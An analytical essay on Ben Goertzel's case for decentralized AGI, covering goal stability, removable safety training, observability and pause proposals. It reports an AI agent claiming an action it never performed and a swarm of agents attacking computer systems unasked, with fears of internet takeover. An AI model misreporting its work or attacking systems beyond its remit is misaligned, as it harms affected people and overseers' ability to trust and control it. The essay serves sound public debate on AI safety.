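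Goertzel has another reason for hope, which doesn't require every mind to start out kind. The archive shows that Goertzel published a post called "Why the Good Guys Will Usually Win" in July 2023, with the subtitle "a Sketch of an Argument". He told Shapira that agents who share ideas freely can solve more hard problems than agents who hide things from each other. He therefore expects superintelligences to form a "mindplex", something between a single mind and a society. (Yudkowsky coined the word for him.)

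A contributor to *When does competition lead to recognisable values*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that machines might develop trust, coalitions and even affection without including humans in any of it. People who run a fishing fleet likewise cooperate very well without benefiting the fish. Cooperation may also lose out in competition. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, explores ways in which good values could be at an inherent disadvantage against "locust-like" ones. Goertzel admitted to Shapira that if all the AIs in a mindplex were selfish, joining them together might not help much, and that a mindplex could itself be malevolent.

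### Raising an AGI

Goertzel compares giving an AGI its starting values to raising a child. He told Shapira that raising a child to be warm and compassionate is "not that hard", and that his own three grown children are pretty nice people. When Shapira asked how much of the compassion was built in, Goertzel answered that the capacity is built in and a loving upbringing brings it out, so an AGI would need both. Its designers would put compassion among its top-level goals and equip it to understand itself and others. Then people would raise it by working with it on useful things such as education, healthcare and science. He considers this no harder than other major engineering achievements, and blames money and politics for how few people are trying.

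Yudkowsky had answered a version of this in a 2008 essay, "Detached Lever Fallacy". He argued that love helps make a child kind because evolution has already given the child machinery that responds to it. Giving the same love to an AI without that machinery is like pulling a lever that isn't attached to anything. Goertzel's answer is to build the machinery, which is sensible, but building it is most of the difficulty. In 2010 he wrote that human values are "nebulous and fuzzy and ever-shifting" and that people grasp them largely through experience and empathy. This was an argument for teaching an AGI by living with it, but it also suggests that nobody knows exactly what to build in beforehand.

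When he spoke to Shapira, his own experimental agents had no sophisticated goal system. He planned to add one by the end of summer 2026 and to start studying that fall how agents drift from their users' wishes.

A failed upbringing is also more dangerous in an AGI than in a child. One of Goertzel's admirers commented under the essay that good parenting can't guarantee that a child or an AGI won't turn out to be a psychopath. A human psychopath lives among billions of people of roughly equal ability who can restrain him, while a superintelligence might not have any equals.

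### Goals that survive self-modification

Even a well-raised AGI could lose its values when it rewrites itself. Goertzel spent much of 2025 on the mathematics of this problem, and told Shapira he had a reasonably rigorous argument that a compassionate, well-designed superintelligence would probably stay compassionate. The argument uses fixed-point theorems. A fixed point is something a process leaves unchanged. Here the process is a round of self-modification, and the goal system should be the fixed point.

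He also gave an informal version, in which he wants to alter his own hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory. If he were intelligent enough, he could first simulate how the world would go with his altered self in it, and drop the plan if the simulated Goertzel turned cruel. A superintelligence might be able to check its upgrades this way, but a system near human level couldn't do it nearly as well.

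Goertzel admits two gaps in his argument. He has no proof for systems that are only about as intelligent as people. He also has no argument that a superintelligence which "starts out an asshole" would become kind, and said he had tried and failed to convince himself that it would. The second gap is especially damaging because, if foresight protects a mind's goals, it should protect cruel goals as well as kind ones, and a bad start could become permanent.

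He says the main obstacle to a stronger result is that nobody has a workable formal model of the human world. Research on guaranteed safety faces the same obstacle. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe and a verifier that checks the AI against both. Goertzel responded in May 2024 with "Provably Safe AGI is Potentially a Very Dangerous Concept".

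He had explained his doubts about such proofs in 2010. A proof about software applies to the real world only if its physical assumptions are right, and physicists sometimes revise those. "Safety" is hard to turn into a precise goal. He also suspected that any highly intelligent system with realistic computing power would be partly unpredictable. His own design for a provably safe AGI, called GOLEM, needed far too much computation to build.

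The newer programme escapes some of this. Martinez Sune, replying to critics on LessWrong, says it seeks a numerical limit on the probability of failure, not a promise that failure will never happen. Unpredictable behaviour therefore doesn't rule it out, but the limit is only as reliable as the world model and the specification, and Goertzel's objections to those still hold. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by a co-author of the paper, calls formal verification critically important for AI safety. Goertzel partly agrees. He told Shapira that replacing the world's software with formally verified software would be a very good idea, but doubted that it would guarantee against a rogue AGI.

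### "π percent"

When Shapira asked for his probability of doom, Goertzel said there was no rational way to estimate it, but that if he had to pick a number it would be π percent, because pi is a very nice number. Taken literally, his joke means about one chance in 32, or roughly 250 million expected deaths. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade above 10 percent. Franzen worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people, which was also Goertzel's greater fear in 2010.

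Goertzel argues for going ahead with AGI because humanity may destroy itself without it, using nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or something not yet invented. He thinks AGI could help prevent this and also cure disease and ageing. In 2010 he described the harm of delay as "you're killing my grandma". "A Beneficial AGI Manifesto", from November 2023, opens by urging readers to help bring beneficial AGI about "sooner rather than later".

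Shapira pointed out that the comparison needs numbers. If civilization had an 80 percent chance of wrecking itself by 2100, a risky AGI might be worth a try, but at 10 percent caution would make more sense. Goertzel wouldn't choose between 20 and 80 percent, and called trying to estimate such odds "a fool's game". He may be right that nobody knows the odds, but in that case he doesn't know that building AGI soon is the safer course.

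He is more definite about when the danger will peak. He thinks it will be between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence, when governments and companies will try to use the new systems against each other. In an arms race, the side whose AI rewrites itself most recklessly may get ahead. He also suspects that a system is more likely to go rogue in this period than later. He adds in the essay that automation could destroy jobs faster than new ones appear, and that this could lead to terrorism and fascist crackdowns in countries too poor to pay a basic income. His mathematics provides no guarantee for this period because the systems would be too close to human level.

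### What the fear itself might do

In the essay, Goertzel also accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of making the bad outcome they predict more likely. He expects fear to drive AGI development underground, into the hands of the least scrupulous people, or to produce regulation that gives a small elite control. Careful people would leave the field to those who don't care about safety.

In a good example from the 2026 post, Goertzel says that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* alarmed Elon Musk in 2014, and that Musk then set out to build AGI himself and control as much of it as he could. But Musk accepted the warning from Yudkowsky and Soares's side without accepting their remedy, which is for governments to stop everyone, including elite laboratories, from building superintelligence.

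By September 2026 Goertzel acknowledged that the people raising the alarm now included practical people who worked on real AI systems, and that much of what they said was reasonable. Even if their warnings have bad effects, that doesn't affect whether the warnings are true. The effects would also be quite different if governments could enforce a halt, which Goertzel considers almost impossible.

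## The case for decentralized AGI and against a slowdown

Goertzel thinks governments can't halt AGI, so he focuses on who builds and controls it. He wants it to run on a worldwide computer network that nobody owns, and several organizations are working on the parts.

SingularityNET, the oldest of them, runs a platform where developers sell AI services for a cryptocurrency token. In 2024 it merged its token with those of Fetch.ai, which makes software agents, and Ocean Protocol, a marketplace for data. The three formed the Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) Alliance and named the merged token ASI. Goertzel joked to Shapira that "building a token called ASI is easier than building the actual ASI". The cloud-computing network CUDOS joined the alliance later in 2024, and Ocean Protocol left in October 2025.

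ASI:Chain is to be the alliance's own blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain without a central owner. Goertzel planned to launch it around the end of 2026, with contracts written in MeTTa, Hyperon's programming language. He imagines professionals paying perhaps $500 a month for an AI assistant that runs on the chain. Even if they paid in dollars, the system would convert the money into ASI tokens, which AI agents would use to buy services from one another. At the time of the debate, ASI tokens had a total market value of $541 million.

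The newest organization is OpenBGI, short for "open beneficial general intelligence". Its foundation will hold the open-source code and govern the mission under terms that Goertzel wants to make irrevocable. Its commercial arm, OpenBGI Labs, will sell products through joint ventures in fields such as medicine and robotics. Goertzel expects OpenBGI to be the biggest user of SingularityNET's network. He leads SingularityNET and is setting up OpenBGI, so his organizations and the token would gain if people accepted his case for decentralization.

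### Why he distrusts a single owner

Goertzel argues that if one faction can capture AGI's infrastructure, one very probably will. He wouldn't trust any single party with it, "including my own sweet self". His main example is OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a nonprofit and in 2019 set up a "capped-profit" company that could pay investors a limited return. Goertzel says he could see at once that this created a commercial company plus "a nonprofit with no money and no teeth". He could also have cited November 2023, when the nonprofit's board fired Sam Altman as chief executive and rehired him within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave.

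The last five years had no comparison group of leading labs that nobody could capture, so they weren't the "controlled experiment" on this question that Goertzel calls them. OpenAI's history does support the weaker claim that a company may not keep to its charitable mission once it needs billions of dollars from investors. That is a problem for OpenBGI too, since it also pairs a nonprofit with a company and is looking for capital. Goertzel told Shapira that both halves would have money and staff, but he was still working on the agreements that would stop the company from squashing the nonprofit.

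He also argues that decentralization is good for business, because a government or a drug company will hesitate to build on an AI system if a board decision or a takeover could redirect it. That is a fair selling point, but customers would need to know that the decentralized system is hard to capture too. In *$2M stolen in triple attack on Fetch.ai, NuNet, and SingularityNET*, Toon (2026) reported that a hacker used keys from the ASI Alliance's ecosystem to create tokens belonging to four projects, and made about $2.25 million. The hacker went through a bridge, which is software that moves tokens between blockchains. The hacker did not steal an AI, but a few secret keys gave them power that the network's participants had never agreed to.

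### Warm and cold alignment

In "Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1", from the summer of 2026, Goertzel argues that decentralization is also safer. He begins by distinguishing two things he thinks people mean by "alignment". In the warm sense, an aligned AI shares people's goals and is on their side, while in the cold sense it can have any goals as long as it never does anything horrible to them. He calls the cold version "acatastrophe" and says that nearly every serious argument about AI catastrophe requires only this version.

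His next aim is abundance, meaning enough food, water, energy, healthcare and education for everyone. This requires an AI that is also disposed to help, though the AI could still have very strange tastes or ultimate ends. He thinks full agreement on values is almost surely unnecessary. It also wouldn't guarantee safety, since most people who have caused mass destruction had recognizably human values.

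Goertzel uses the distinction to argue against Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10 to 20 percent. Hinton has suggested giving a superintelligence "maternal instincts", and Goertzel objects that this is the hardest version of the problem. But Goertzel's own plan to build compassion into an AGI and raise it lovingly also sounds like warm alignment.

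The cold version may not be much easier. To avoid ever doing anything horrible, an AI would have to recognize horrible results in unforeseen situations and keep avoiding them even when they would help it achieve its goals. Goertzel hopes to achieve this mostly through architecture. He wants people to be able to observe the AGI's thinking, check its changes to itself and share control of it, and he wants stolen copies to be of little use.

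### The pause and the defensive race

The post is a reply to Anthropic and OpenAI. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed keeping open the option to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced AI. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* said this seemed like "a throwaway response to a looming apocalypse". But Anthropic did describe how a pause might work, with well-resourced labs in several countries agreeing to stop under the same conditions and able to verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic compared this to nuclear arms control, though it conceded that such agreements had taken decades and that "we don't have that long".

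Goertzel takes that concession as close to an admission of defeat. He adds that nuclear weapons don't make countries richer, whereas a pause would mean poor countries giving up a technology that was visibly improving their economies. He also thinks verification would work only if AGI needed huge training runs in data centres that inspectors could find. If AGI could run on ordinary computers, inspectors wouldn't know where to look.

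OpenAI wants the United States to keep its lead and ensure that AI strengthens defence faster than attack. Goertzel replies that anyone who has a model's weights (the numbers adjusted during training) can train away its defensive habits. The customer also decides how to use the model, and that customer may be the Pentagon, whose head has promised to "go on offense, not just on defense". In any case, Goertzel expects other countries to have the same capability within months. He calls OpenAI's plan for oversight toothless because the government's evaluator could not block a release.

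The point about ordinary computers is Goertzel's best argument against a pause, but it depends partly on his own success. He writes that "in the world this architecture brings about, the chokepoint is gone." If Hyperon fails, AGI may still need large data centres that inspectors could check. So he is telling Anthropic that a pause is unenforceable while trying to build the system that would make it unenforceable. He could answer that somebody else would build it if he didn't. That answer gets some support from Kaplan's disclosure that most of the 2026 Claude models took less computing than outsiders had estimated.

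### The seven hinges

Goertzel thinks both companies wrongly treat a single setting, such as speed, as decisive. In his view, the effect of any such setting depends on seven conditions, which he calls hinges. He argues that his own system, Hyperon running on ASI:Chain, makes each condition as favorable to survival as any architecture can.

| Hinge | The question | Goertzel's answer for Hyperon on ASI:Chain |
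|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint | Will the first AGI need a giant computer that governments can find and limit? | No. It will run on scattered, ordinary machines, so nobody can enforce a pause. |
| Observability | Can people tell what a near-AGI is doing, and whether it has rewritten itself? | Yes. They can read its chains of inference and search its memory, which they can't do with an LLM. |
| Takeoff | Will self-improvement be gradual or sudden? | Nobody knows, but its improvements should come in steps that people can follow. |
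| Forkability | Can someone run off with a copy and use it for their own ends? | They can copy the code but not the living network, which holds most of the value. |
| Lead-scaling | Does the whole network keep pulling ahead of a breakaway copy? | Yes. Each new participant enriches the network's shared model of the world. |
| Offense–defense | Does an early advantage help attackers or defenders more? | Thousands of independent observers can find and repair harm quickly, but they can't recall a released virus. |
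| Stewardship | Do the people in charge want what is good for everyone, and are they competent? | Participants will govern together, within constitutional limits and with reputation counting in decisions. |

Goertzel doesn't claim that decentralization is automatically safe. He thinks ordinary open release, in which a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, is dangerous because the new owner can strip out the safety training. He makes the same argument against OpenAI. His case therefore depends heavily on forkability and lead-scaling. If a lone copy of his AGI would be nearly as capable as the network, his plan has the same problem. Part 2 proposes "cryptographic laterality" to make the network harder to copy.

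### How weak would a copy be?

Copies of some things are worth much less than the originals. Anyone can download all of Wikipedia, but the download doesn't include the editors who keep it up to date. The same might be true of an AGI whose abilities came mainly from many cooperating agents.

OmegaClaw isn't like that so far. Its code is public, and Goertzel told Shapira about plans for a version that developers could run on their own machines. Much of OmegaClaw's ability comes from an ordinary LLM. Once his team adds a compassionate goal system, a user could presumably delete that system and keep most of the agent's usefulness.

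Openness also makes the network easier to copy, since outsiders who can search its memory to check it may be able to copy what they find. Goertzel expects a breakaway copy to fall behind because the network keeps improving, but the copy's owners could continue to use the public improvements while keeping their own secret. Something like this happened with Linux, which he holds up as a model for AGI. Google built Android on the Linux kernel and has far more control over Android than any ordinary contributor does.

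A breakaway group might not need to keep up with the network to do great harm. Goertzel himself imagines terrorists using an AGI a tenth as intelligent as the network to design a virus, hiding in a bunker for a month while it kills most of humanity, and coming out to conquer what is left. He admits that his design can't rule this out, and that a determined government might rebuild enough of the network's advantage somewhere else. He replies that secrecy doesn't give robust protection either, because spies steal secrets and engineers work out how things were done. But even a few months of secrecy could give defenders time to prepare vaccines or screen orders for dangerous DNA. The hinges solve the problem of removable safety training only for abilities that need the whole network, and designing a virus may not be one of them.

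Observability is a more convincing advantage, at least for the parts of Hyperon that aren't neural networks. A reader of the post pointed out an easier way to get some of it. One of the reader's AI agents reported an action it had never carried out, and a separate check of the actual result caught the error without anyone seeing inside the agent. A closed lab could do the same with an LLM.

People may see a problem in a decentralized network and still be unable to stop it, because the network has no owner who can switch it off. Its participants would have to notice the danger and agree on a response, perhaps during the six to twelve months Goertzel expects between human-level AGI and superintelligence.

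The participants in a decentralized network might not represent everyone, because they will be people with tokens, computers or technical skill. Goertzel says that the network's goals will be a blend of theirs, and so closer to the general good than the pursuit of profit or national power. In the same post he asks who would pay a basic income in the Central African Republic if AGI took over people's work. Most people there would have little say in the network. He also concedes that large token holders could take control of its governance, and that his team has no proven way to prevent this.

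In *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, Naam (2026) makes a simpler case for spreading AI widely. He compares a world with one supremely powerful AI to a messy one in which almost everyone has access to powerful systems. He argues that plural societies have been more resilient and freer, so anyone who thinks AI is an exception must prove it. That is a reasonable starting point, but AI might let a small group design a plague, which the technologies he mentions, such as the printing press and the cell phone, don't.

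Axios' *First look* (2026) describes one proposed option between those two worlds, a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China in which several companies would develop AI slowly instead of racing in secret. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the proposal's authors, said that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders could check their safety work. This would provide much of the scrutiny that Goertzel wants without giving anyone a copy of the model to misuse.

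### What would keep the balance?

Shapira asked how a world full of superhuman AIs, controlled by many different parties, would stay in balance. Goertzel answered that he expects cooperating superintelligences to form a union called a mindplex. Its members could exchange parts of their minds directly instead of relying on speech and writing as people do, and he thinks this would let them coordinate far better than human societies do.

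This answer applies only after superintelligence arrives. Goertzel considers the period just before that the most dangerous. For that period, he asked whether people would rather have groups in every country pursuing their own ends with AGI, or Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin each controlling a big AGI. He doesn't think a benevolent world government is a realistic alternative.

Open AGI, which many people would prefer, wouldn't take anything away from Trump, Xi or Putin. Each could download the public system, add a government's money and computers, and still have more power than other groups. Decentralization might stop them from being the only people with AGI, which would have some value, but it would also give AGI to anyone else who wanted to use it as a weapon.

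### The argument with Amodei

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, once called even a substantial slowdown untenable because authoritarian states would carry on regardless. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026), Amodei (2026) asked the industry to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

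Amodei proposed three steps. Each leading company would give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Training would continue throughout, and he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well.

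In November, Amodei (2026) repeated in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable. He called for laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The laws would also limit full recursive self-improvement and pace the most advanced AI. He described the proposal as an early outline and said Anthropic had taken first steps toward following it voluntarily.

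Goertzel responded to the first essay within two days, in a post whose title calls the slowdown "precalculatedly abortive". He sees Amodei's appeal as a mix of sincere worry, self-interest and elitism, and explains it with three layers of self-deception. He argues that evolution left people torn between their own interests and their tribe's. Civilization made this worse, as Freud argued, because what is good for one person often isn't good for a society of millions, so people repress their wishes and wear masks. They then lie to themselves about how well they are managing. As a result, people explain their own motives in ways that protect their self-image and may not be accurate.

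Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is also suspicious, but for more specific reasons. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public while boasting of a $30 trillion market. He agrees that commercial competition is dangerous, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself.

Goertzel's psychological explanation would fit almost any appeal by almost anyone, so it can't show that this one is wrong. Anthropic's actions are better evidence. Amodei wrote in November that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators, as he had promised in September. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei had also disclosed a delay in training. These steps don't show that the industry has slowed down, but they make it harder to argue that Amodei never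 meant to slow down.

The doubts about enforcement are more serious. A company can admit evaluators without a treaty, but if Goertzel is right that new capabilities spread within months, labs in democracies would lose their lead if they slowed down alone to gain a year or two. Amodei would seek coordination with China while keeping the export controls that limit its access to advanced chips. That approach works better if advanced AI continues to need a lot of specialized hardware, which is the first of the points on which Goertzel's case depends.

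Goertzel wants AGI to run on a network that nobody owns, because he doesn't think anyone can be trusted to control it. He writes that good and evil dynamics run through everyone, so it is a mistake to look for the right people to put in charge. He doesn't favour every kind of acceleration, but when Shapira asked whether he would double the speed of all AI research if he could, he said yes, because "I think I can get there before these guys anyway". Doubling everyone's speed wouldn't change who came first, though, and it would halve the time available for testing.

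His theory of self-deception applies to that answer as well. After comparing ways to avoid catastrophe, he concluded that the safest was the architecture he had spent decades developing, run on a blockchain that would increase demand for his organizations' token. He may still be right, but his case depends on a breakaway copy being weak, and nobody can test that properly until the network exists.
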